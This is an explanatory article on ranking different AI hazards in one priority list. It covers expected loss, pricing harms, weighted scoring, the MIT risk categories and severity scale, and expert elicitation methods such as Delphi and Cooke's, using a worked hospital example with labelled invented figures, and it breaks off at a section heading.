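# How to rank very different AI hazards in one priority list

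## What a priority list of AI hazards has to compare

Risk ranking puts hazards in order of priority so that an organisation can decide which to deal with first. Environmental agencies have done it since the 1980s. Organisations that use AI now have to rank hazards as different as chatbots that give wrong advice, services that go down, criminals who use AI to break into networks, and automated decisions that treat one group of people worse than another. One management team has to cover all of them from one budget, so an engineer who spends a month on backup servers cannot spend that month checking a screening tool for bias.

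These hazards have little in common. An outage stops everyone's work for a few hours, and the server logs record it to the minute. Wrong advice reaches one person at a time, perhaps thousands of times a year, and many of those people never report it. A biased screening tool hurts members of one group, often without their knowledge, and the harm may be discovered only years later, when somebody compares results between groups. An organisation may never have suffered a crippling cyberattack, and must then rely on evidence from attacks on other organisations and the opinions of specialists. Ranking all of these hazards in one list requires a quantity that they share.

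### Hazard, risk and expected loss

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as an AI service that can fail. A risk is a hazard together with how likely its harm is and how bad it would be. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly treats risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences.

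*Risk management* (2018), the text of the International Organization for Standardization's standard ISO 31000, defines risk more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and its size depends on whose objectives count. A missed diagnosis that never leads to a lawsuit may ruin a patient's life without affecting the hospital's finances. Anyone drawing up a priority list therefore has to decide first whose losses to include.

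Severity is how bad the harm is if it happens. Likelihood is how probable the harm is, or how often it happens, in a stated period. The number means little without the period, because a 1% chance per year is about ten times as high as a 1% chance per decade. ISO's definition of likelihood covers both objective and subjective estimates, given in figures or in general terms. It includes both an outage rate from five years of logs and a security officer's hunch, and a reader cannot tell them apart unless the author labels them.

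Exposure is the number of opportunities for a harm to occur, such as questions put to a chatbot or patients put through a screening tool. It links a failure rate to a count of events:

frequency = exposure × probability of harm per opportunity

expected loss = frequency × average loss per event

Suppose a chatbot answers 4 million questions a year and one answer in 2,000 leads to harm. The frequency is 2,000 harmful events a year. If the average event costs $5,000, the expected loss is $10 million a year, which is roughly what the annual loss would average over many similar years. If people use the chatbot twice as much, the expected loss doubles, so a hazard can climb a priority list without any change in the technology.

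### The advice from ISO and NIST

ISO 31000 gives guidance on risks of every kind, and ISO does not offer it as a standard for certification. An organisation following it identifies its risks, then analyses each one's consequences, likelihood and existing controls, and how confident it can be in the estimates. It then compares the results with criteria it set beforehand and decides what to do. The resulting plan should state the order in which the organisation will act.

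NIST gives similar advice for AI, arguing that trying to eliminate risk entirely can backfire because some failures will happen anyway and the attempt uses up scarce resources. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the framework that lists recommended outcomes, has organisations draw on past uses, public incident reports and outside feedback to estimate the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. They then prioritise risks by impact, likelihood and available resources or methods. Where severe harm is already occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, NIST wants development and deployment to stop until the organisation can manage the risk, rather than have the hazard ranked with the others.

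Neither ISO nor NIST explains how to weigh a wrong diagnosis against a day without a booking system. ISO leaves each organisation to decide how to measure consequences and determine the level of a risk, and NIST acknowledges that experts do not agree on robust ways to measure AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes ISO 31000 as advising effort in proportion to expected harm, but the standard's own text does not go that far. ISO notes that severe and highly uncertain events can be hard to quantify, and that combining techniques generally gives more insight into them.

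As of December 2026, both texts are under revision: ISO has a third edition at the committee-draft stage, and NIST is preparing a new version of its framework. A separate NIST draft on technology risk, open for comment until December 7, deals more directly with the problem of comparing unlike hazards. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the draft is meant to help organisations express technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can divide resources among competing types of risk. The draft lists AI among its technologies, under the name "super intelligence", alongside cybersecurity and privacy.

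### The environmental forerunner

The main precedent for such a list comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 1986 and 1987, about 75 of its senior managers and staff compared 31 environmental problems, and the agency published the results as *Unfinished Business*. Konisky's *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis* dates the start of comparative risk analysis, the ranking of environmental problems by relative risk to guide policy, to that publication. The staff compared the problems within four categories: cancer, other harm to human health, ecological damage, and "welfare", which included losses such as damaged crops and buildings. They counted only residual risk, the risk that remains after the controls already required by law are in place. Anyone ranking AI hazards also has to decide whether to count existing controls, because a chatbot belongs in a different place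 on the list if a nurse checks its answers.

EPA's spending did not match its staff's view of the risks. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that hazardous waste sites, for example, received extensive public attention and federal funds, although the staff considered them a relatively low risk. Indoor air pollution and pesticides, which the staff considered worse, received far less. EPA's priorities did match what the general public feared most. Spending departed from the staff's view partly because each EPA office carried out its own statute, so the agency generally did not ask which problem was worse.

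The agency's head, William Reilly, then asked its Science Advisory Board to review the exercise. In EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), the board's committee of 39 scientists, engineers and managers praised the attempt but doubted many of the results. The subcommittee on human health questioned whether any ranking of health risks could be accurate at the time, because data on exposure and toxicity were so poor. The list of 31 problems also followed the agency's laws and departments, so it mixed pollutants, such as those in drinking water, with sources, such as mining waste, and groups of people, such as workers. It omitted problems outside those laws and departments, such as the loss of wildlife habitat.

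The committee said future rankings should consider the number of people and other organisms exposed, the likelihood of harm among them and the severity of the effects, and should give heavy weight to a problem's duration and geographical spread. It did not expect better data to settle every comparison, because some depend on value judgments, such as whether a risk to the aged is worse than a risk to infants. EPA's advisers held that such judgments will influence a ranking and that they should.

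A large risk is also not always the best place to spend money. The group that ranked cancer risks for EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987) warned against treating its ranking as a list of regulatory priorities, because it had not assessed how far each risk could be reduced or at what cost. Three years later, the first recommendation in *Reducing Risk* was that EPA aim its efforts at the opportunities for the greatest risk reduction.

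### Four hazards in one health system

In this example, a health system (a group of hospitals and clinics under one management) has to rank four AI hazards. The example uses invented, round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Hazard | Events per year | Average loss per event | Expected loss per year | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attack on the network | 0.01 | $1.2 billion | $12 million | 1 |
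| Wrong advice from a chatbot | 2,000 | $5,000 | $10 million | 2 |
| Biased screening tool | 400 (patients harmed) | $20,000 | $8 million | 3 |
| Outage of an AI service | 2 | $3 million | $6 million | 4 |

A frequency of 0.01 means one attack in a hundred years on average. The order by expected loss is attack, advice, bias, outage. The largest expected loss is only twice the smallest, although the loss from a single event ranges from $5,000 to $1.2 billion and the frequencies differ by a factor of 200,000. Multiplying frequency by loss gives similar results for four very different hazards, which makes the method attractive but is also a reason to examine its inputs closely.

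The attack's rank depends on its frequency, which is very uncertain. If an attack happens once in 120 years, the expected loss falls to $10 million and the attack ties with wrong advice. At once in 150 years it ties with the biased tool, at once in 200 with the outages, and if attacks are rarer still it drops to the bottom of the list. No health system has records long enough to tell these rates apart. But a health system could estimate the outage figure from a few years of logs, and that estimate would be unlikely to be off by a factor of two.

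### The assumptions behind expected loss

To use the formula, the health system has to put a price on every harm. Some prices are easy to find, such as the overtime, cancelled appointments and repairs that follow an outage. The $20,000 for each patient whom the screening tool fails is harder to set, because it has to cover a late diagnosis, months of worse health and perhaps a shorter life, none of which comes with a bill. If the managers decide that $25,000 is fairer, bias ties with wrong advice, and above $30,000 it moves to the top of the list, even though nothing about the tool or the patients has changed. EPA's advisers objected to pricing harms by what people say they would pay to avoid them, because few people would pay anything for plankton or fungi, yet valuable ecosystems depend on both. A health system also has assets that nobody thinks to price until they are gone, such as patients'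 willingness to tell a doctor the truth.

Expected loss also treats an average as all that a decision-maker needs to know. For wrong advice this is nearly right. If the events are independent of one another, their number will stay within about 90 of 2,000 in nineteen years out of twenty, and the health system can budget for them. (Even here the average conceals something. An average of $5,000 fits 2,000 patients who each pay for a needless visit and lose some wages, and it fits equally well one death priced at $10 million and 1,999 answers that cost nobody anything.)

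In any given year, the attack will cause either no loss or a loss of something like $1.2 billion, never the average. A manager who stays for ten years has about a 90% chance of never seeing the attack, even though it heads the list. An insurer or a national government with hundreds of separate risks like this could still use the average, provided that they do not all strike at once. A single health system might not survive the one bad year, so it has reason to give the attack more weight than the $12 million average suggests. EPA's advisers made the same argument about slow and irreversible environmental damage. They wrote that when a risk is grave enough and recovery takes long enough, society should treat the expense of early action as a kind of insurance premium and accept it on incomplete evidence. People who insure their houses already accept this reasoning, since the premium is normally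 more than the average loss from fire.

Finally, the formula leaves out who is hurt. A loss of $8 million counts the same whether it falls on 400 patients from one ethnic group or is spread across everyone who uses the hospitals. Many people would consider the concentrated loss worse, especially if that group already receives poorer care. NIST lists failure to account for differences between affected groups among the pitfalls of risk measurement, and notes that the people harmed are not always users of the system. Clinicians use the screening tool, for example, but its errors harm patients. If the managers counted only what the health system itself pays, most of the $8 million could be left out of the table, while the cost of the outages would still be included.

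One response is to give more weight to some victims or kinds of harm. Another is to take a hazard out of the calculation because the law forbids the harm outright. This is compatible with ISO's guidance, under which decisions about risk treatment should take account of an organisation's obligations and the views of those affected, as well as economics.

### The main methods

The methods in use differ mostly in whether they use numbers and where those numbers come from. Analysts can define the hazards carefully and convert their harms to one severity scale, in money or another unit. When records are sparse, they can use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining experts' estimates. In one form, the Delphi study, anonymous experts see the group's answers and may revise their own over several rounds. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a table that assigns a priority level to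 each combination of likelihood band and severity band. Others count and weight the events in an incident database, a collection of reports that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. In deliberative ranking, groups of people study the same descriptions of each risk, discuss them and rank the risks without a formula, and someone then has to combine the members' judgments. Some organisations adopt an existing ranking from elsewhere, such as the annual list of health technology hazards from ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation.

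## Defining the hazards and putting unlike harms on one severity scale

### How the choice of categories changes the order

The health system's managers gave wrong advice from the chatbot one row in their four-row table. They could just as reasonably have given it two, one for patients and one for clinicians, because the two groups ask the chatbot different questions. If each group accounts for half of the loss, each row costs $5 million a year. Wrong advice then falls from second place to the bottom two rows, below attack ($12 million), bias ($8 million) and outage ($6 million), even though the chatbot makes as many mistakes as before.

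Splitting the attack into separate rows can also lower its rank. Suppose half of the expected attacks would lock the hospitals' files for ransom and the other half would steal patient records. Each half costs $6 million a year, no more than the outages, and wrong advice leads the list if it is put back in one row. Department heads therefore have a reason to define a problem broadly when they want money for it and to split it when they want it to get less attention.

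Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000) argue in *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* that any practical ranking has to group hazards into a manageable number of categories, and that defining those categories takes value choices that can greatly affect the result. They expect most organisations to do best by starting from initiating events or "environmental loadings", such as the amount of a pollutant released, and then adjusting the categories for other considerations. They also recommend trying several schemes and borrowing from each. For AI, the initiating event might be a wrong answer or a failed server.

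The environmental rankings of the 1980s and 1990s show how much lists of hazards can vary. EPA ranked outdoor air pollution as three separate problems, while Vermont and Clinton County, Ohio, ranked it as one. Konisky found that no two of the more than forty projects had used the same list. Some differences were local (Minnesota included feedlots, and Arizona included valley fever), but others came from the choice to sort problems by pollutant, by source, by pathway such as air or water, or by who or what is harmed. The US National Academies' *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process* describes a study that could cover dioxins alone or all of the thousands of organochlorines, the wider class of chlorine compounds. Toxicology can inform that choice, but it remains a judgment, and the chemical industry has a large stake in it.

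If hazards are scored by expected loss, anyone can undo a split by adding the rows back together. This doesn't work for severity levels on a scale of 1 to 5, because two level 3s have no meaningful sum. Under either method, it is sensible to rank the hazards twice, once with the doubtful categories merged and once with them split, to see which positions stay the same. Where the rankings differ, the remedies are a good guide to whether to merge the categories. If one improvement to the chatbot would protect both patients and clinicians, the harms to both groups belong in one row, but if the clinicians need training and the patients need a phone call from a nurse, two rows will be more useful to managers.

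### The 24 categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository

An organisation can also borrow its categories. The best-known set for AI comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository. Peter Slattery and colleagues collected 1,725 risks for it from 74 earlier frameworks. Most of the risks fit into 24 categories, grouped into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, human–computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and failures of AI systems themselves. Saeri and colleagues used these 24 categories in their survey of experts.

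The categories differ greatly in breadth. "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" covers governments that build autonomous weapons as well as lone criminals with off-the-shelf tools. Bias is split into two categories: unfair discrimination, and systems that work less well for some groups than for others. Saeri and colleagues accepted the broad categories because their experts already had a long questionnaire to fill in, and they acknowledge that the grouping may hide important distinctions.

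The health system's four hazards fit the scheme badly. The attack on its network goes into the same category as biological weapons, so a hospital manager who looked up the experts' rating for weapons and cyberattacks would learn very little about ransomware. The biased screening tool could go into either of two bias categories. Wrong advice could count as false information, overreliance on AI or a lack of capability, and the outage fits only loosely under "lack of capability or robustness".

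Some categories also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with abilities, such as weapons design or hacking, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or the system's own misaligned goals. Harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon belongs under weapons and cyberattacks, but Saeri and colleagues concede that an AI system that helps somebody make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both categories. Yet in their supplementary notes they say the taxonomy was designed to be mutually exclusive, which they call important because the experts had to rate clearly distinct risks. Their concession is more convincing, because both definitions mention weapons development. When both categories rank near the top of a list, the same danger may appear twice.

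"Competitive dynamics" raises a different problem because it is a cause of harm rather than a harm itself. Its definition describes developers or states racing one another, which makes them more likely to release unsafe, error-prone systems. The race hurts people only when one of those systems gives false information, leaks data or fails, and each of those harms already has its own category. "Governance failure" is similar. An expert who rates the severity of competitive dynamics has to imagine some of the harms from other categories and count them again. These causes may still be excellent places to intervene, since a rule that slows the race might reduce ten harms at once, but they belong on a separate list that notes which harms they contribute to.

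### Pricing harms in money or in healthy years

A list of clearly separate hazards still has harms of different kinds in its rows. Health economists often put illness and death on one scale with the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which stands for one lost year of healthy life:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + (years of illness × disability weight)

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Suppose that among every 100 patients whom the biased tool fails, two die eight years early and another 20 spend a year in poor health with a weight of 0.2. The deaths account for 16 DALYs and the illness for 4, a total of 20, or 0.2 for each patient. If the managers value a healthy year at $100,000, the loss per patient is $20,000, the figure in the original table.

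Analysts usually estimate the value of a year of life from studies of willingness to pay, which use surveys or actual choices, such as the extra wages workers demand for dangerous jobs. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It depends on what people can afford, so an analyst who used each group's own answers would count a poor patient's death as a smaller loss than a rich patient's. Government agencies generally avoid this by using one average for everyone.

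The two methods can give very different prices for the same death. A death that comes eight years early counts as a loss of $800,000 at $100,000 per year of life, but $10 million as a statistical life. The biased tool causes eight such deaths a year among its 400 victims, so the second method raises its annual loss from $8 million to more than $80 million. Both figures are defensible, but if one department prices deaths from wrong advice by the life and another prices deaths from late diagnosis by the year, the final order will reflect their choice of method. Whoever compiles the list has to use one method for every row.

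Counting healthy years lost also leaves out most of the harm from an outage, such as lost staff time and income. The National Academies describe a radiation accident in Brazil in 1987, in which two men looking for scrap metal broke open a capsule of caesium-137. Four people died and 50 needed treatment for contamination. The clean-up cost $20 million, and the wholesale value of farm produce from the surrounding state fell by half. A ranking based on health alone would treat this as a local accident and leave out the economic damage.

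Money can serve as a scale for both kinds of loss, but people surveyed on the price of something like a patient's trust may be answering a question they had never considered.

### Weighting several kinds of harm

Weighted scoring avoids putting a direct price on harm. Each kind of harm is scored separately, as an "attribute", and decision-makers judge how much each attribute matters. In *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions*, Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2005) identified 39 possible attributes for ecological hazards alone. They had 125 members of the public rate 83 hazards on subsets of these, and the average ratings were correlated closely enough to reduce to six factors, including human impacts, aesthetic impacts and controllability. Most organisations will want a similarly short list, because a harm that appears under two names receives two weights.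 Willis and colleagues also note that earlier ranking projects had used very different measures, none clearly better than the rest.

Three attributes are enough for the health system: healthy years lost, money lost, and the number of patients who receive worse care because of the group they belong to. Swing weighting, a standard technique in decision analysis, then takes five steps.

1. For each attribute, find the worst level among the hazards. Here these are 80 healthy years, $10 million and 400 patients.
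2. Score each hazard from 0 for no harm to 100 for the worst level, so that wrong advice, which costs 60 healthy years, scores 75 on health.
3. Imagine a year in which none of these harms occurs, and ask which single "swing" from nothing to the worst level would be the most serious. Suppose the managers choose the loss of 80 healthy years. That swing gets 100 points.
4. Judge the other swings against it. The managers give 60 points to losing $10 million and 40 to unequal care for 400 patients.
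5. Divide each number by the total of 200, which gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Multiply each hazard's scores by the weights and add them up.

| Hazard | Healthy years lost per year | Money lost per year | Patients with worse care because of their group | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased screening tool | 80 | $0 | 400 | 70.0 |
| Wrong advice from a chatbot | 60 | $4 million | 0 | 49.5 |
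| AI-assisted attack on the network | 20 | $10 million | 0 | 42.5 |
| Outage of an AI service | 20 | $4 million | 0 | 24.5 |

At $100,000 per healthy year, the health and money columns add up to the same expected losses as in the original table, but the weighted order is bias, advice, attack, outage. The attack fell from first place to third because the managers value a healthy year at more than $100,000 and also give weight to unequal care for its own sake.

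The weights imply dollar values for the other harms, even though nobody stated any. If 80 healthy years get 100 points and $10 million gets 60, the years are worth about $16.7 million, or about $208,000 each. By the same arithmetic, the managers have valued the unfairness to each patient at about $16,700, on top of the damage to that patient's health. If these figures shock the managers, they should go back to step 4.

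The questions have to be about swings because the importance of health or money depends on how much of each is at stake. Almost everyone at a hospital will say that health matters more than money, but if the hazards differed by only two healthy years and by $10 million, a weight of one half on health would be hard to defend. The weights therefore apply only to the list they were set for. If the managers add a hazard that causes the loss of 800 healthy years, each existing health score falls to a tenth of what it was, and the managers have to judge the swings again.

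Adding up the scores also assumes that how bad one harm is doesn't depend on the others. That assumption fails if a manager thinks a lost year is worse when discrimination caused it. The manager then needs a more complicated formula or a separate attribute for the combination. As a different check, a team at Carnegie Mellon University asked people both to rank the risks directly and to weight the attributes. EPA's *Continued Development of Methods for Characterizing and Ranking Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks* reports that the researchers used the two resulting rankings to help participants reach a considered judgment.

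### The anchored scale in the MIT Delphi study

Setting prices and weights takes time, and few people will work through five steps for each of 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues used anchored severity levels instead. They described what each of five levels would look like for ten kinds of harm, and the experts chose the level whose description matched the harm they expected.

The ten kinds of harm come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) draws on a year of classifying about 100 reported AI incidents. It divides harm into tangible harm, which a third party can observe and verify, and intangible harm, which generally cannot be seen directly. The tangible categories are harm to physical health or safety, financial loss, property damage, infrastructure damage and environmental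 damage. The intangible categories are harmful content, bias, violations of human or civil rights, violations of democratic norms and violations of privacy.

CSET's annotators agreed most often about deaths and less often about intangible harms. In one case, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so it failed to show the match. Some readers would call that a nuisance, while others would say it caused the referee or the fans emotional distress. People who cannot agree whether an intangible harm occurred are unlikely to agree on how severe it was. Hoffmann and Frase left severity for later work.

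Simon Mylius, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, supplied the severity levels. He needed them for a tool that uses a language model to classify reports in the AI Incident Database, because the MIT categories describe types of risk and have no separate categories for injuries or lost money. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025), he attached measurable criteria to CSET's ten categories where he could. His scale measures relative severity within each category, and he does not claim that a level in one category is equivalent to the same level in another.

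Saeri and colleagues adapted the scale for the Delphi study. Four of its ten columns give an impression of the whole:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | None, or noticeable bias | Minor violations at most |
| 2 Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear or systemic discrimination | Election interference |
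| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread or institutionalised discrimination | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression, up to conditions like apartheid | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Systemic oppression worldwide | Global collapse of democracy |

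MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, says that when a risk might cause several types of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that any of those harms reached. This instruction combines ten separate scales into one, which works only if level 4 on one scale is about as bad as level 4 on another, an equivalence that Mylius declined to assert.

The casualty and dollar thresholds in the table don't imply a consistent value for a life. Level 3 begins at one casualty or $1 million, and level 4 at 100 casualties or $100 million, so both imply $1 million a life if the casualties are deaths. Level 5 begins at a million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 a life. As a result, an event that kills 900,000 people is severe when judged on deaths alone, while a financial crash that costs $100 billion and kills nobody is catastrophic. At $10 million a life, those 900,000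 deaths would be a loss of $9 trillion.

Political harms are even harder to place on the scale. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that there is no easy way to decide how many deaths would equal systematic voter suppression. They placed permanent authoritarian rule on the same level as more than 1 million deaths, but suggest that it might be closer to 100 million. They also suspect that some experts focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that people can picture the thresholds more easily for an attack than for a gradual social change. They propose a separate Delphi study to agree on the scale.

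The financial column also has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. The catastrophic level originally began at $10 billion, where the severe level ends, but six experts who tested the questionnaire while thinking aloud found this threshold too low. Some risks, such as cybercrime, already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, and other research on global catastrophes tends to start at $100 billion or more. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of the severe level where it was, so a loss of $50 billion now belongs to no level. They decided against a sixth level because it would have made the task harder for little extra precision. They could instead have extended the severe level to $100 billion, although it would then have covered losses that differ by a factor of a thousand. The gap affects the study's main results, which are chances of catastrophic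 harm. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes in the anchors could push individual risks above or below the 10% mark they use for comparison.

The highest-level rule also discards information. Hoffmann and Frase describe how the Dutch tax authority, using a risk model, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The families lost their benefits, and many fell into debt. Immigrants suffered disproportionately because the model treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk. Under the rule, the rating reflects either the financial loss or the discrimination, whichever is rated higher. An otherwise identical scandal without discrimination could get the same rating.

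The levels are too wide for a single organisation. The expected yearly losses from all four of the health system's hazards fall in level 3, although the attack would reach level 4 if it happened. The rating also depends on what the rater counts as one harm, so two analysts using nearly the same table could reach opposite conclusions about chatbots. A single wrong answer costs $5,000 and is negligible, but a year's 2,000 wrong answers are substantial. Saeri and colleagues asked about harm from each risk over five years, whereas the AI Incident Tracker, which grew out of Mylius's work, rates one incident at a time. The tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* acknowledges that this approach misses harms that build up over many events, such as the loss of jobs.

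Finally, the Delphi rubric has no column for some harms. It covers people, their institutions and the environment, but not suffering in animals or AI systems. Yet one of the 24 risks was the welfare of AI systems that might be sentient. The researchers told the experts to rate it using the column for human and civil rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate". The experts found this difficult, and several said that their ratings reflected confusion. Saeri and colleagues therefore left this risk out of their main charts and caution against taking its low ratings as a sign that it is unimportant. The rubric also has no column for psychological harm, which matters for chatbots that talk to frightened patients. The AI Incident Tracker has since added psychological harm, child sexual exploitation, and damage to people's knowledge and beliefs, for a total of 13 categories.

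### Whether to put a price on rights

The $20,000 that the health system assigns to each victim of the biased tool covers only lost health, not the wrong of receiving worse care because of one's ethnic group. If the managers decide that this wrong is as bad as the medical harm, they would double the figure to $40,000. The expected loss from bias would then rise to $16 million a year, and the tool would move from third place to first. Keeping the original figure would also be a judgment, because it gives the discrimination itself no weight.

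The main argument for making the weights explicit is that any order of priority implies them. If the managers rank bias below wrong advice, they are acting as if each biased decision cost less than $25,000, whether or not anyone has done the calculation. Once the figure is written down, a patients' representative can dispute it, and a colleague can check whether the hospital uses the same value for a lost year in every row. Explicit weights also help keep harms that are hard to measure from being neglected. An outage comes with a precise bill, and a committee that relies on impressions may well give it more attention than an injury that nobody has costed.

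One argument against pricing rights is that a price lets large enough savings justify a violation. Suppose the biased tool saves the health system $9 million a year in staff time. If its harm is priced at $8 million, the tool produces a net gain of $1 million and the managers should keep it. But a patient's right to equal care is supposed to rule out this trade. A higher price would only raise the savings needed to justify the discrimination.

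The National Academies list rights and fairness among the considerations that risk studies often leave out, and their examples suggest that better risk estimates would not have settled disputes over them. Some opponents of adding fluoride to drinking water question the science, but they also object that people can't choose whether to be exposed, and proof of healthier teeth does not answer that objection. Chester, Pennsylvania, a largely poor and African American city, already had two oil refineries and a waste incinerator when state officials proposed to calculate the extra health risk from one more plant. Residents' representatives replied that the city was already bearing more than its share. The regional EPA office then agreed to study the city's pollution as a whole.

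Strictly refusing to weigh rights also creates difficulties. Protecting rights takes staff and money, so one right can compete with another. For example, the same engineer may be needed to correct the screening tool and to stop the chatbot leaking medical records. The National Academies describe a similar complaint from US state and local officials, who said that federal environmental rules took money they could have used to reduce other risks. A mayor may have to choose between reducing chemical residues in water and reducing birth defects, traffic accidents or violent crime. A screening tool also cannot have exactly the same accuracy for every group, so somebody has to decide how large a difference violates the right.

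The objection to prices is much stronger when deciding whether to allow a violation at all than when deciding which repair to make first. The health system could therefore set a limit in advance and withdraw any tool that exceeds it, whatever the tool saves. For example, it could require that no group's cancers be missed at more than one and a half times the rate of any other group's. A tool within that limit could still miss 3% of cancers in one group and 2.5% in another, and the managers would need a weight to decide whether to close that gap before fixing the chatbot.

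## Asking experts how likely and how severe each hazard is

How often AI-assisted attacks happen decides whether that hazard comes first or last on the health system's list. No hospital has records that could settle the figure, so the managers can ask people who know about attacks. But one security consultant might give a figure ten times another's. Expert elicitation is meant to make the answer depend less on whom the managers ask and how they word the question.

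### How an elicitation works

The organiser first chooses the experts. For an attack on a hospital, one specialist may know the criminal groups, another the hospital's network and a third the insurance claims of other hospitals. Fifty specialists from one field who have all read the same reports know little more than five of them would. Specialists also tend to think their own subject is important, which is often why they chose it. The organiser can't prevent this, but can record each expert's field and employer and check whether estimates differ between groups.

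A question for experts needs a defined event and a deadline. Nobody can answer "How likely is a serious AI attack?" without deciding what counts as serious, what counts as AI and what period the question covers. It would be better to ask for the probability that, between January 2027 and December 2031, intruders using AI will make the health system's patient records unavailable for more than 72 hours. Anyone could check afterwards whether this had happened.

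The form of the question also affects which hazards look important. AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and half of those who replied said 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises that framing. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that included an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the answers suggest that researchers are not very concerned about an existential threat. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put a 5% chance on extinction and still worry most about something else. But an organiser who asked for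 a probability for one hazard and used an open question for another could not compare the answers.

Experts should give a range as well as a best guess, since an expert who says "once in 100 years" may mean "between 80 and 120" or "I have no idea". In a common format, experts give three figures: one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. For severity, experts can instead divide 100 points among several levels of harm.

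The organiser then shows the experts one another's answers and reasons and lets them revise, which helps catch misunderstandings. For example, a specialist who expects an attack every 20 years may have counted attacks that the hospital would stop within an hour. She can correct her answer once she sees what the others counted.

Finally, somebody has to combine the answers. Suppose five specialists expect one attack every 20, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 years, respectively. The mean of their annual frequencies is 0.0136, so the attack's expected loss is about $16 million a year and it ranks first. The median is 0.005, which gives $6 million and a tie with outages for last place. The first specialist accounts for almost three quarters of the mean. She may be the only one who knows about a new criminal group, or she may be wrong, and nobody can tell which from the five estimates alone. The managers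 should choose between the mean and the median before they see the answers, because afterwards they may choose whichever gives the order they wanted.

### Delphi rounds and Cooke's method

Because the experts in a Delphi study stay anonymous through every round, they find it easier to disagree with a famous colleague or to change their minds without embarrassment. But every expert's judgment normally counts equally, and agreement in the last round can come from tiredness or a wish to fit in as well as from better reasons.

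Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives experts unequal weights. The organiser mixes in test questions to which she knows the answers and the experts do not, such as how many hospitals in a certain region reported ransomware last year. For each one, the experts give the three figures described above. These figures divide the possible values into four bands. If an expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest band, 45% in each of the two middle bands and 5% in the highest. Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by bad luck, miss those shares by at least as much as she did:

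calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2N × Σ s ln(s / p))

Here N is the number of test questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in a band, p is the share that should have fallen there, and χ² is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom. A second score, for information, is higher for narrower ranges, so experts can't do well by always giving very wide ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and analysts usually give no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff.

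Suppose the specialist who expects an attack every 20 years and the one who expects one every 200 years each answer 20 test questions. Assume that each specialist's misses are split evenly between too high and too low, and that the other answers are split evenly around the middle figure.

| | Expects one attack in 20 years | Expects one attack in 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| True answers inside the 90% range | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
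| Calibration score | 0.006 | 0.62 |
| Information score | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Product | 0.012 | 0.62 |
| Share of the weight | 2% | 98% |

Weighting the two specialists equally gives an expected loss of $33 million a year from the attack, far above every other hazard. Cooke's weights reduce it to about $7 million, which puts the attack third, behind wrong advice and bias. The first specialist's narrower ranges don't make up for her lower calibration score, because calibration scores can differ by a factor of a hundred, while information scores rarely differ by more than a small multiple.

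Cooke and others have compared the two kinds of weights on data from dozens of past studies. Performance weights have usually done better, although their advantage shrinks on test questions that weren't used to set the weights. The harder problem for AI hazards is finding test questions that resemble the real question. Questions about last year's ransomware reports are relevant to judging next year's attacks, but it is much less clear what would test someone's judgment about the end of democracy.

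Managers who can't recruit specialists may ask a language model instead. The same test would show whether the model's estimates deserve any weight, provided the test's answers were not in its training data. A hundred answers from one model should not count as a panel of a hundred experts, because they all come from the same training.

### How the MIT study questioned its experts

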